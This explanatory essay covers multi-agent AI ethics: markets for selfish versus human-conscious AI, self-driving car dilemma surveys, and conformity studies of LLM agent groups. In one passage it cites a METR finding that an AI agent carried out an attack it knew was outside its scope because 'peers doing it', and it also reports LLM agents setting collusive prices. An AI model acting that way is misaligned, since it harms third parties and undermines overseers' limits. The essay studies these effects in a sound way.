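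Human-conscious AI can't outcompete selfish AI when both are on sale, because selfish AI earns its owner much more. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that regulators must require human-conscious AI, and they want developers to prove that a system cannot behave otherwise. They base this conclusion on comparing a market that offers all four types with one that offers only the human-conscious type, and they did not simulate a regulator.

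Making AI free removes the inequality but not the waste. Everyone adopts an AI, mostly a selfish one, and average wealth ends up at 150, because an advantage that everyone has cancels out. In a separate model, free AI can widen the gap between a majority and a minority. Members of each group cooperate among themselves and defect against the other group, and AI reduces everyone's mistakes. If the majority is 80% of the population, its members gain nearly twice as much from AI as minority members do.

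### What the AI has to know

The model's most important assumption is that an AI knows what every outcome is worth to both sides. The human-conscious type depends on this most, since it must also work out what its opponent would have earned from another human. A selfish AI facing a human needs only its owner's payoffs and a forecast of the human's action. An AI often knows its owner's interests much better than a stranger's, so realistic errors would probably hurt the beneficial human-conscious type more than the selfish type.

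Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that values are hard to learn from behaviour. An AI that watched slaves work might infer that they preferred working to resting, because it wouldn't see the punishment for refusing.

The people in the model also have unusually little power to protect themselves, because they can't refuse to deal with someone who owns a selfish AI. They care only about their own wealth. The researchers suggest letting either side reject a deal, which might give a better-informed AI a reason to offer fair terms. They also suggest letting people pay for AI per meeting, which would allow poorer people to use it.

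### Cars that would sacrifice their passengers

Surveys about self-driving cars suggest that real buyers face a similar conflict. In six online studies, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked 1,928 Americans about cars that would kill their own passengers if this saved more people on the road. *Science* published the work in 2016. The answers in the table are on scales of up to 100 points, except in the first two rows.

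| People | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 451 | Should a car sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian? | 23% approved |
| 259 | How likely are you to buy a car that would protect you and a relative, or one that would sacrifice you both for a larger group? | Medians of 50 and 19 |
| 267 | How do you rate a car that kills its passenger to save ten: its morality, for others to own, and for you to buy? | Medians of 50, 50 and 33 |
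| 376 | Should the law make cars sacrifice a passenger to save ten people? | Average between 33 and 46 |
| 393 | How likely are you to buy a car without such regulation, or with it? | Medians of 59 and 21 |

Bonnefon and colleagues found that people approved of utilitarian self-driving cars and liked others to have them, but preferred to buy a different kind themselves. They call this a social dilemma. Laws are the usual remedy, but the researchers warn that requiring utilitarian cars could lead to more deaths if it made people keep driving themselves.

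Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year and driverless cars would prevent 90% of them. If everyone switched, 100 deaths would remain, which is the most any crash algorithm could prevent. If the benefit is proportional to the number of people who switch, a law that reduced uptake by more than a tenth would cause more deaths than even a perfect algorithm could prevent.

### Do buyers really want selfish cars?

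Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Autonomous vehicles* (Morita and Managi, 2020) also found that people in Japan tend not to want "moral" cars. But *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan, found only a small gap between what people thought cars should do and what they would choose for themselves. In the UK, 55% thought all cars should save the most lives, and 46% would choose such a car for themselves. In Japan, 55% thought cars should save pedestrians, and 57% would choose one that did.

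Takaguchi and colleagues also asked people to choose between cars at different prices. On average, UK respondents valued a car that saved the most lives about £3,170 more than one that protected its occupants, and Japanese respondents valued it about £6,470 more. Selfish buyers would have valued the car that protected its occupants more.

People's answers changed when they thought about their families. In the UK, 23% would normally choose the car that protected its occupants, but 57% chose it when they imagined a young relative often travelling in it. When they imagined that relative as a frequent pedestrian, half chose the car that saved pedestrians. Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017) had argued, in a commentary also called *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, that Bonnefon's respondents considered only the passenger's perspective and might forget that car buyers are pedestrians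 too.

That criticism is stronger when applied to laws than to purchases. My car's algorithm doesn't protect me when I'm on foot, because the cars that might hit me are other people's. So a self-interested buyer who remembers that they also walk still wants a selfish car surrounded by utilitarian ones. A law changes everyone's car at once, so someone who both drives and walks could reasonably support it.

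How a car is described matters as well. Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, asked 460 people in China about a car that must choose between its owner and five pedestrians. About 44% would buy a utilitarian car and 42% an egoist one, but 77% would buy a "hybrid" that put its owner ahead of pedestrians and otherwise saved the larger group. The hybrid does the same thing as the egoist car when the choice is between its owner and pedestrians. People may have preferred it because it treated pedestrians better in other crashes, or because its description was gentler. The order may also have contributed, since everyone read about the hybrid last, after three less popular options.

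None of these respondents was spending real money. Virtual reality makes the danger more vivid, but it still isn't real. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) reports that about half the participants consistently drove off a virtual cliff to save a single person. The surveys show that buyers' self-interest could block a good rule, but not how often it would.

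### What firms have reason to sell

Manufacturers have so far tended to favour their customers. According to *All things equal*, a study of experts' views on such dilemmas, Mercedes-Benz announced that it would put occupants' safety first, and Google described a patent for a car that positions itself within its lane to reduce its own risk. Lane positioning may matter more than the cliff dilemma. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites Patrick Lin's argument that everyday design decisions about who bears risk are more serious than rare dilemmas. A cyclist might notice a difference of a few centimetres in a car's lane position that its buyer would hardly notice.

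Firms face the same conflict when they choose their own agents. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained one version of GPT-4o to maximise its own payoff and another to give weight to what would happen if everyone acted alike. They had the models set prices in a market with two sellers. When the prompt stressed competition, the selfish version charged the Nash equilibrium price and the moral version charged significantly less. When the prompt encouraged collusion, both charged more than the equilibrium price, but the moral version charged less than the selfish one. Customers would prefer the moral agent, but a profit-seeking firm wouldn't, because a seller whose rival charges the equilibrium price loses profit by charging less.

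### Changing what pays

Liability could make a selfish agent behave better without changing its motive. Suppose the owner in the worked example must compensate the human for any loss. Action A then earns the owner 3 − 3 = 0, B earns 2 − 1 = 1, C still loses 2 and D earns 0. The selfish AI switches to B, and the human loses nothing after compensation. Society still misses the larger total from C because the owner receives no reward for helping. Liability also requires a court that can measure the loss, and it cannot compensate a pedestrian who has been killed.

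Agents could also cooperate only with cooperators. Take the human-conscious AI and change one thing, so that two of them maximise their total when they meet. Fernandes and colleagues didn't simulate this type, but their averages allow a rough estimate. If a share $c$ of people own one and the rest have no AI, average wealth would be

$$f_{\text{owner}} = 378c + 180(1-c), \qquad f_{\text{human}} = 205c + 150(1-c).$$

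Owners do better at every value of $c$, so adoption should continue until everyone has one and average wealth reaches 378. The rule achieves the same result as compulsory utilitarianism, but people adopt it voluntarily. If selfish AI is also on sale, however, the new type earns more only when its owners outnumber people without AI by about two to one. It also has to recognise other AIs of its type, which gives selfish developers a reason to build imitations.

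A less kind version of conditional cooperation would exploit humans as selfish AI does and cooperate only with AIs that follow the same rule. It would earn more than selfish AI whenever at least two people owned it, so it could win in the market even though it would leave everyone without AI just as poor as selfish AI would.

For cars, Takaguchi and colleagues suggest subsidies or a choice of settings. Only 47% of their UK respondents would buy a car if every car had to protect its occupants, but 77% would buy at least one of the three kinds offered. They also suggest offering a choice at first, then requiring all cars to save the most lives once few people still drive themselves.

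The adoption model supports regulating early. Before anyone owns an AI, average wealth is 149, and a human-conscious rule would raise it for owners and non-owners alike. Once 54% of people own selfish AIs worth 370 to them, the same rule would cut their wealth by more than half, and they could outvote everyone else. The two recommendations differ because an early rule for cars might keep people in more dangerous vehicles, whereas a late rule for AI would have to overcome opposition from owners who profit from the harm.

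### Is a rule that nobody would buy still a guideline?

A critic could say that a rule is useless if no owner would choose it. On this view, researchers should consider only rules that would survive in a market, and the utilitarian AI's excellent score is irrelevant.

The best reply is that owners rarely write their agents' rules. Developers set the defaults, and regulators can bind all developers at once. A German government commission laid the groundwork for such regulation in 2017 by issuing 20 principles for automated driving. They ban crash algorithms that take account of people's personal attributes and, according to Takaguchi and colleagues, also ban sacrificing pedestrians to save occupants. *Goodness behind a wheel* notes that highly automated cars already operate in some American cities. Passengers who hire these cars don't choose the algorithm, so the operator's decision matters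 more than the passengers' preferences.

A default set by one developer is fragile if customers can compare products and switch, as they do in the adoption model. A regulator is in a stronger position, but still needs people to comply. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, treat a norm that most people ignore as a sign of a mismatch between the norm and the society. They want agent-based models that estimate when compliance would collapse under different penalties. They also want measures that separate people who accept a norm from people who merely fear punishment, a distinction that matters here because an owner who only fears punishment has reason to look for a mechanic who will change the car's software.

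## Why well-behaved agents can produce bad collective results

Even a norm that everyone accepts and follows can produce a society that nobody wanted. In the market for AI agents, owners did harm because they profited from it. Collective harm can also arise in several ways when no agent profits from it or intends it.

### Mild preferences and divided neighbourhoods

In Schelling's segregation model, agents belong to two groups, and an agent moves elsewhere if the share of its neighbours from its own group is below some minimum. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) cites the model as a classic case of mild local preferences that generate strong segregation.

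In a version small enough to work through by hand, six red agents (R) and six blue agents (B) live around a ring, so place 12 is next to place 1. Each agent has four neighbours, two on each side, and is content if at least a third of them (so at least two of the four) share its colour. Two discontented agents of different colours can swap places if both will then be content.

| Event | Places 1 to 12 | Discontented agents | Average share of like neighbours |
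|---|---|---|---|
| The colours alternate | R B R B R B R B R B R B | none | 50% |
| The agents at 6 and 7 change places by accident | R B R B R R B B R B R B | 4, 6, 7, 9 | 42% |
| 4 and 9 swap | R B R R R R B B B B R B | 2, 11 | 58% |
| 2 and 11 swap | R R R R R R B B B B B B | none | 75% |

Every agent is satisfied in both the mixed ring and the divided one. Each swap changed the surroundings of agents that stayed put. When the blue agent left place 4, the blue agent at place 2 lost one of its two blue neighbours, so it moved too. The result also depends on the order of moves. If the agents at 6 and 7 had swapped back, the ring would have returned to its mixed pattern.

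The ring can still divide if the agents prefer mixed company. Suppose each agent also dislikes being surrounded entirely by its own colour, so it is content only with two or three like neighbours. The same swaps can still happen, because each leaves both movers with three like neighbours. The ring divides as before, even though a designer who examined any one agent would find that it liked diversity. The agents at 3, 4, 9 and 10 are now discontented, but no swap would satisfy both partners.

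### Small risks across a fleet

Schelling's agents cause segregation by changing one another's surroundings. Cars can do collective harm without affecting one another at all.

Most discussion of crash ethics concerns a single dramatic choice. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes a typical case, in which a child runs into the road in front of a tunnel and the car's software calculates that it can't brake in time. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) is associated with a statistical version of the trolley problem, in which ordinary driving choices shift small risks from some road users to others and the ethical effect appears only across many vehicles. The bull bar in the title is a metal frame that protects the front of a car but can make a collision worse for a pedestrian.

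Suppose a self-driving car often passes between a lorry and a cyclist. By keeping a little further from the lorry, it lowers its occupants' risk of death from 2 to 1 per billion passes, but raises the cyclist's from 2 to 4. (These numbers are illustrative.) A car that makes 1,000 such passes a year would kill one extra cyclist every 500,000 years. A million such cars would together save one occupant a year and kill two more cyclists.

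The deaths in this example add up, so a risk too small to worry about in one manoeuvre matters across the fleet. Nobody could discover the problem by testing one car, and even a year of data from the whole fleet might not be enough, because with the car in its original position, chance alone would produce four or more cyclist deaths in about one year out of seven.

A target for total safety could also miss the problem. The German principles for automated driving, which Bonnefon and colleagues quote, permit licensing only if the systems are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. If humans caused ten deaths in the same billion passes, both lane positions would meet this standard, since one causes four deaths and the other five.

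Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* points out that a self-driving car makes a sequence of decisions under uncertainty, so engineers may not be able to tell in advance what it should do in a particular situation. They can still choose its usual lane position and measure the effect on each group of road users, if they have data from enough cars.

### How conformity can trap a group

Language-model agents can influence one another just by stating their opinions. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured this influence in nine models, using 100 pairs of opposing opinions such as "mandatory voting" and "voluntary voting". In their main experiments, 50 agents run on the same model. The program repeatedly picks one agent at random, shows it a shuffled list of the opinions all the others support and prompts it to choose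 which one to support. The agent has no memory and doesn't see its own previous answer.

If $N_a$ agents support opinion $a$ and $N_b$ support opinion $b$, the group's collective opinion is $m=(N_a-N_b)/N$. It is 1 when everyone supports $a$, 0 when the group is evenly split and −1 when everyone supports $b$. For almost every model and pair, the probability that an agent chose $a$ fitted the formula

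$$P(m)=\tfrac{1}{2}\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)]+1\}.$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, so $P$ rises from 0 to 1 as support for $a$ grows. The number $\beta$ measures conformity. When $\beta$ is zero the agent answers at random, and when it is high the agent almost always follows the majority, unless the majority is small and the agent's bias points the other way. The number $h$ measures bias towards $a$. An agent is undecided when $m=-h$, so $h$ is the size of the opposing majority that its bias can offset. With $h=0.1$, it is undecided when 55% of the others support $b$.

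In one experiment, agents running on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that began evenly split settled on self-identification. When 70% of agents began with biological sex classification, some runs ended on each option, and when 90% did, nearly every run ended on biological sex classification. De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment, because the group ends up opposing the view it would have reached from an even split. It didn't happen when the same model chose between renewable energy and fossil fuels, or when Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta, chose between the two gender options.

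### When a group can stay on the wrong side

The values of $\beta$ and $h$ determine which groups can get stuck. Count an answer of $a$ as +1 and an answer of $b$ as −1. The next answer then has an expected value of $2P(m)-1=\tanh[\beta(m+h)]$, and the group stops drifting when this equals its current average:

$$m=\tanh[\beta(m+h)].$$

Suppose the agents are biased towards $a$, so $h$ is positive. With $\beta=2$ and $h=0.1$, the equation has three solutions, at about 0.97, −0.20 and −0.93. The middle one separates the starting points that lead to the other two. If less than about 60% of the group initially supports $b$, opinion rises to 0.97, where nearly 99% support $a$. If more than that support $b$, it falls to −0.93, where over 96% support $b$ despite their bias towards $a$.

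As the bias grows, the watershed and the lower resting point move closer together. At a critical bias $h_c$ they meet, and beyond it both disappear. At the meeting point, the curve $\tanh[\beta(m+h)]$ just touches the straight line $m$, so its slope must also be 1. The slope of the curve is $\beta(1-\tanh^2[\beta(m+h)])$, and the tanh term equals $m$ there, which gives

$$\beta(1-m^2)=1,\qquad m=-\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}.$$

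Putting this value of $m$ back into the equation and solving for $h$ gives the boundary:

$$h_c(\beta)=\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}.$$

For $\beta=2$, the square root is 0.707 and its inverse tanh is 0.881, so $h_c=0.707-0.881/2\approx0.27$. A group whose bias is weaker than $h_c$ can get stuck on the side it disfavours, while a stronger bias always brings it back. When $\beta$ is 1 or less, no group can get stuck.

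The table gives the boundary for other levels of conformity. The last column shows the critical bias as the chance that an agent picks its favoured opinion when the other agents are evenly split.

| Conformity $\beta$ | Critical bias $h_c$ | Chance of picking the favoured opinion in an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 99.8% |

Highly conformist agents can therefore stay on the side they disfavour, even if they would almost never choose it in an evenly split group. A finite group could still switch sides if enough agents happened to answer against the majority. Physicists, who use the same equation for magnets, call such a long-lasting but impermanent state metastable.

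De Marzo and colleagues tested the boundary with 20 random pairs per model, starting each group with 95% of its members on the disfavoured side. The boundary correctly separated the pairs for which the group stayed on that side from those for which it returned to the favoured side. More than 60% of all pairs fell in the metastable region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for ChatGPT. The Gemini and ChatGPT models were small commercial models from 2025: a light version of Gemini 2.5 with reasoning switched off, and GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning. The figures may therefore not apply to agents that reason before they answer. Rewording the prompt preserved the S-shaped curve but changed $\beta$ and $h$ enough to move some pairs across the boundary.

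They also found that a temporary group of agents with fixed opinions can sometimes tip the rest into a state that lasts after those agents leave.

### Is an opinion a fair proxy for alignment?

An AI system is usually called aligned if it acts in accordance with human intentions or values. De Marzo and colleagues measure only whether a group ends up on the side its members lean towards. Their pairs include cats and dogs, coffee and tea, and pizza and pasta, and settling on pasta wouldn't make a group of agents misaligned. Reasonable people disagree about many of the political pairs, so a model's leaning can't be the standard for what is right. If the leaning were harmful, conforming to a better majority would be an improvement.

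The task also encourages conformity. The agent must choose between two short phrases, and it sees no arguments, only what others support. Following the majority is sensible here when nothing depends on the answer. De Marzo and colleagues measured each model's bias within these groups, so the measurement does not fully support their claim that every agent is aligned when tested alone.

Still, agents may conform in their actions as well as their stated opinions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The agent cited both the impossible task and its peers' behaviour, so the remark doesn't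 show how much its peers influenced it. An experiment could separate the two reasons by asking agents to choose between permitted and forbidden actions while varying how many others had already broken the rule. If the same S-shaped curve appeared, the boundary would apply to serious rule-breaking as well as to minor preferences, such as liking tea.

### Why the size of the group matters

In De Marzo's simulations, every agent sees the whole group. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that meet one partner at a time. Each agent in a pair chooses one of two words, and each gains 100 points if the words match or loses 50 if they don't. An agent remembers up to five recent meetings and doesn't know the size of the population.

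An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five meetings can have 1,365 different memories. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word with each memory, then used these probabilities to simulate populations far too large to run on the models themselves. They tested four models and eleven pairs of words.

Groups often amplified a preference that single agents already had, but sometimes they reversed it or developed one where single agents had none. A single Llama 3.1 70B agent with an empty memory preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Single agents on all four models had nearly identical tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", yet groups settled on "her" with two of the models and "his" with the other two.

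A test of a single agent with an empty memory covers only one of the 1,365 situations it may face. In a small group, a word that gains an early lead by chance soon fills most agents' memories, and the group settles on it. These early chance differences average out in a large group, so the result depends on how agents respond to what they remember. As one population of GPT-4o agents grew, the share of runs that settled on the same word rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100%.

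The population at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. De Marzo and colleagues compared groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that bias tended to weaken in larger groups while conformity held steady or grew, so larger groups may get stuck more easily. The constitution studies always used six agents, so rules that worked in them may not work in much larger groups, even if every agent follows them.

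Neither word in Flint's game is better than the other, so a group that always picks the same one is biased but not necessarily doing harm. In *Human Values Matter*, however, the collective results include starvation.

### Changing what the agents value

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed 25 GPT-4o agents in a community with three factories. Each agent eats about one unit of resources a day and starts with about eight, so it has roughly a week to find a living. A factory with $n$ workers produces a fraction

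$$\eta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.3(n-6)}}$$

of its maximum output and divides it equally among them. The three maximums add up to 25 units. If the agents spread out evenly, they produce only about 17 units a day and eat 25. To survive, they have to organise themselves better, and they can also share resources, merge factories, attack one another or pay to create new agents.

The researchers told agents to embrace or reject one of ten basic values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They then estimated how many agents a community at its stable size could lose before it would tend to collapse. In these runs, each agent had an even chance of receiving the instruction.

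| Instruction | Losses the community can absorb |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0 agents |
| Reject tradition | 21.4 agents |
| Reject power | 11.2 agents |
| Reject benevolence | 5.4 agents |

The result for benevolence is unsurprising, especially as the prompt told agents to disregard the wellbeing of others. The result for power is more interesting because agents that rejected power were told to value equality, fairness and mutual respect, yet their communities were more fragile. Zhang and colleagues suggest, based on the agents' conversations, that these agents opposed hierarchy so strongly that they had little incentive to expand. Embracing power didn't help either, since it reduced the population and made betrayal more common.

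When agents embraced tradition, the cooperation score rose from 0.9 to 1.0 and the equality score from 0.5 to 0.7, but the population was slightly smaller. Whether tradition is good for the community therefore depends on which outcome is measured.

The share of agents with a value mattered too, and sometimes a small increase had a large effect. The location of these tipping points is uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues ran only three simulations per setting and report the tipping points inconsistently. They write in one passage that rejecting benevolence causes an abrupt change at about 25% of agents, and in another that abrupt changes for benevolence occur at about 50%. They also note that they designed a harsh environment in which cooperation is unusually important, and that prompts change an agent's behaviour only temporarily. A second model, from the French company Mistral, showed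 similar broad patterns.

### Does alignment compose?

Großmann argues that alignment does not compose, meaning that a group of agents can be misaligned even when every agent in it is aligned. Similarly, a machine can be heavy even when each of its parts is light.

He argues that if testing one model is enough to show that it is safe to deploy, the model must stay aligned when it interacts with other aligned models. But researchers now propose separate tests for whether a group is aligned, which suggests that the guarantee for the individual did not extend to the group. Passing the group's test wouldn't be enough either, because the group will go on to deal with people, institutions and changing incentives. He concludes that developers have to establish alignment again at each level.

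Besides De Marzo's work, Großmann cites Shen and colleagues, who studied organisations made up of models trained to follow the constitution of Anthropic's Claude. These organisations achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He also cites Bajaj and colleagues, who changed a group's decisions by changing the order in which its agents interacted, while keeping the models and prompts the same.

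Großmann concedes that these studies define alignment in different ways and that none shows its agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The studies show that current training doesn't guarantee good group behaviour, but a critic can reply that the agents already had hidden flaws, which interaction only exposed.

Harsanyi's act-utilitarian voters offer a better argument for the claim, because they have no hidden flaws. They are impartial, but they can all stay at home and lose a measure that would have benefited everyone. This shows, without an experiment, that agents who each meet at least one reasonable definition of "well-behaved" can still produce a bad result together.

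### Rules that take other agents into account

The voting example also suggests a reply to Großmann, because rule utilitarians in the voters' place would have passed the measure. Perhaps aligned agents produce bad collective results only when designers define alignment too narrowly, and a better rule for individual agents would account for how they interact.

Schelling's ring supports this reply. If, after the accident at places 6 and 7, agents make whichever swap leaves the fewest discontented agents on the whole ring, the agents at 6 and 7 swap back, everyone is content and the ring stays mixed. This rule succeeds where a preference for mixed surroundings failed because it counts the effects on other agents as well. However, it requires agents to know whether each agent on the ring would be content after each possible swap.

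Designers could also make agents less conformist. Lowering $\beta$ from 2 to 0.9 while leaving the bias at 0.1 would stop a group from getting stuck on the wrong side. But only about 74% of its members would settle on the favoured opinion, compared with nearly 99% of a conformist group that started evenly split. Conformity helps a group agree but can also trap it on the wrong side, so the best level depends on how much agreement matters and how likely the group is to start there.

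The studies of conformity and group size are evidence that testing individuals can work. Both sets of researchers predicted group behaviour from how the agents met and how single agents answered under many different majorities or memories. An agent's default answer alone wasn't enough. A safety test could similarly place a single agent among simulated peers that behave well, badly or unpredictably.

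Such tests work when there are few possible situations. An agent in the word game has 1,365 possible memories, but an agent that reads and writes freely has far too many to list. Großmann makes a similar point about designing agents to avoid harmful side effects, a proposal he attributes to Krakovna and colleagues. He says this can work in controlled settings but is much harder to apply in an open society. The reply also risks becoming true by definition. If an agent counts as aligned only when every group containing it behaves well, then any group of aligned agents will behave well, but nobody can confirm that an agent is aligned by examining it alone.

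Pierucci and colleagues point out that, as well as relying on the agents, designers can choose who sees whose messages, who acts first and how much agents remember. In De Marzo's groups, for example, collecting every answer before revealing any would prevent agents from following the majority. In the factory setting, a public list of vacancies might help more than another instruction about benevolence.

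### From a good society back to a rule

Good individual behaviour doesn't guarantee a good society, and observing a good society isn't enough to tell which individual behaviour produced it. For example, different fishing rules gave the same result when the lake was full. The equation for conformity shows that this problem is general.

Suppose 95% of a group has settled on opinion $a$, so $m=0.9$. Rearranging the equation gives $h=\mathrm{artanh}(0.9)/\beta-0.9$, and a different bias satisfies it for every level of conformity. Here are two of the possibilities:

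| Conformity $\beta$ | Bias $h$ | Chance of picking $a$ in an even split | Could the group get stuck on $b$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.04 | 89% | No |
| 1.5 | 0.08 | 56% | Yes |

The agents in the top row mostly decide for themselves, while those in the bottom row have almost no preference and copy one another. The 95% alone isn't enough to tell them apart, but the conformists would be a much worse choice for a group that might start on the wrong side. Hiding the other agents' opinions would quickly distinguish them, and Pierucci and colleagues recommend controlled changes of this kind.

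Harm alone doesn't prove that a system is misaligned. Großmann notes that an aligned system can cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one may happen to cause none.

Even complete knowledge of how a society works may not determine what one member should do, because some good outcomes require unequal roles. Harsanyi's supporters do best when exactly 800 of the 1,000 vote, and their total payoff is 9,200 points whichever 200 stay at home. Over five such votes, their total would be 46,000 whether the same 800 voted every time or they all took turns. If the same 800 always voted, they would get 45 points each and the other 200 would get 50 each. If they took turns so that everyone voted four times, all 1,000 would get 46.

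A measure of equality would favour taking turns but wouldn't determine whose turn it is in a given vote. Giving everyone the randomised rule avoids that question and lowers the expected total by only about 43 points per vote. Whether this small loss is worth accepting so that everyone can follow the same rule is a moral question that can't be settled by comparing totals.

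## How far a simulated society can be trusted

The totals in the voting example are exact because the example specifies who votes and what a win is worth. A rule for real agents has to be based on such facts from the world, and a simulation will still produce a winning rule if those facts are wrong.

### Checking the program and checking the model

Modellers distinguish verification, which means checking that the program does what its designers intended, from validation, which means checking the model's behaviour against the real system it is meant to represent. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) adopts the modeller Robert Sargent's standard for validation, that a model's output should be accurate enough for its intended purpose under the conditions in which people intend to use it. A model of the fishing lake could therefore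 be valid for comparing quotas in ordinary years but not for predicting what fishers do in a famine.

The Artificial Anasazi model shows why both checks matter. It simulates Ancestral Puebloan farmers in Long House Valley, Arizona, from AD 800 to about 1300. It uses reconstructed data on climate and soil, and each simulated household decides every year where to farm and live. The simulated population rises and falls much as archaeologists think the real one did, but even in the best run, some households stay in the valley after the real inhabitants had left.

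Marco Janssen, who rebuilt the model for *Understanding Artificial Anasazi* (2009), found that its code ran in yearly steps although the published description implied monthly ones, which is a small failure of verification. Larooij and Törnberg report that researchers could almost never replicate older agent-based models, and that software bugs had produced some of the published findings.

### Why a good fit can be weak evidence

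The model's builders took its close match with history as a sign that it explained that history. Grüne-Yanoff replies in *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies* that indefinitely many other rules would reproduce the same history about as well. The builders themselves got similar results when they simulated individual people instead of households.

Janssen's replication shows where the match comes from. A plot's basic harvest is

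$$\text{harvest} = y \times q \times H_a,$$

where $y$ is the yield in kilograms for that type of land and that year's rainfall, $q$ is the quality of the plot, and $H_a$ is an adjustment that modellers can set to improve the fit. A household needs 800 kg of maize a year. With $H_a = 1$, a plot in the middle of the valley with $q = 1$ yields 821 kg in a normal year, which is just enough. The model fits best when $H_a$ is between 0.54 and 0.6. At 0.6 the same plot yields 493 kg, and only 692 kg in the wettest years, so only better plots can support a household.

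Janssen concluded that the model's success depends on two parameters that adjust how many people the valley can feed. Setting the population equal to that number fits the historical record almost as well as simulating the households' behaviour. The model's match with history therefore gives hardly any support to a rule copied from these households, such as when to abandon a failing farm.

Probability theory gives the general reason. If $D$ is the known pattern and $A$ and $B$ are two models, then

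$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

If model $A$ had a 90% chance of producing the pattern and model $B$ had an 80% chance, observing the pattern multiplies the odds in favour of $A$ by only 1.125. To choose between the models, a researcher needs a pattern that one is much more likely to produce than the other.

Evidence for the agents' rules can also come from outside the simulation. Grüne-Yanoff compares artificial societies with simulated car crashes, which engineers can trust because they can measure the car and because well-confirmed laws of mechanics govern every part of it. Nobody has comparable laws for people. Behavioural experiments help, but they show what people do in one controlled setting, whereas the simulated farmers follow the same rules while they settle an empty valley, crowd it, start to abandon their fields and finally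 leave.

### People who respond to the rule

A new rule also creates a new setting. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the models governments used to predict the effects of economic policy. Modellers had estimated how people behaved under the old policy and assumed this would stay the same under a new one. But people's habits are partly a response to the policy in force, so a new policy can change them. This objection is known as the Lucas critique.

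Suppose a city is choosing a rule for self-driving cars on a busy street. One candidate is "stop for pedestrians only at the crossing", which is what human drivers do there now. The other is "stop for anyone who wants to cross". The following numbers are illustrative:

- Every hour, 180 people walk an extra 20 seconds to use the crossing, and each of them delays drivers by a total of 5 seconds.
- Another 20 people are too far from the crossing to bother, and each waits 40 seconds for a gap in the traffic.
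- If cars stop for someone away from the crossing, that person doesn't wait, but drivers lose a total of 30 seconds.

The table shows the time that everyone loses per hour, in seconds.

| Pedestrians' behaviour | Cars stop only at the crossing | Cars stop for anyone |
|---|---|---|
| They keep their present habits | 5,300 | 5,100 |
| They take the quickest way across | 5,300 | 6,000 |

In a simulation where people's habits stay fixed, stopping for anyone is the better rule. But once that rule is in force, each of the 180 people at the crossing can save 20 seconds by crossing wherever they are, which makes drivers lose an extra 25 seconds. If more than 40 people start doing this, the rule becomes worse than the alternative.

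The street's existing records can't show whether pedestrians have fixed habits or take the quickest way, because under the present rule both kinds behave identically, with 180 at the crossing and 20 elsewhere. A model of either kind fits the records perfectly, but the two models lead to opposite rules. The taxpayers in Montes and Sierra's model also have fixed habits, since they keep paying whatever the rate.

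### Missing norms and institutions

People's responses also depend on their norms, which many policy models leave out. In *Minding morality* (*AI & Society*, 2020), Diallo, Shults and Wildman argued that a policy simulation is untrustworthy if it omits a society's relevant moral norms. They cited epidemiological models of Covid-19 restrictions that left out the values and norms behind compliance, although widespread non-compliance could defeat a national plan by itself.

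The paper's own evidence comes from a simulated western city with a majority and a minority group. In the version without norms, any two agents who come across each other can interact. In the one with norms, each contact has an acceptability value that depends on the agents' age, sex and group. In the neighbourhood, for example, the value is 1 for two majority men and 0 for a majority man approaching a minority girl. A third version adds a policy that encourages contact between children by raising all the values for such contact to 1. The table shows average results after 30 simulated years.

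| Version | Suspicion of the other group, whole population | Suspicion of the other group, minority | Shared norms, whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Norms | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Norms and the policy | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The middle row shows that the norms account for the entire drop in suspicion. A reader who compared only the first and last rows would wrongly attribute that drop, which is more than a third, to the policy.

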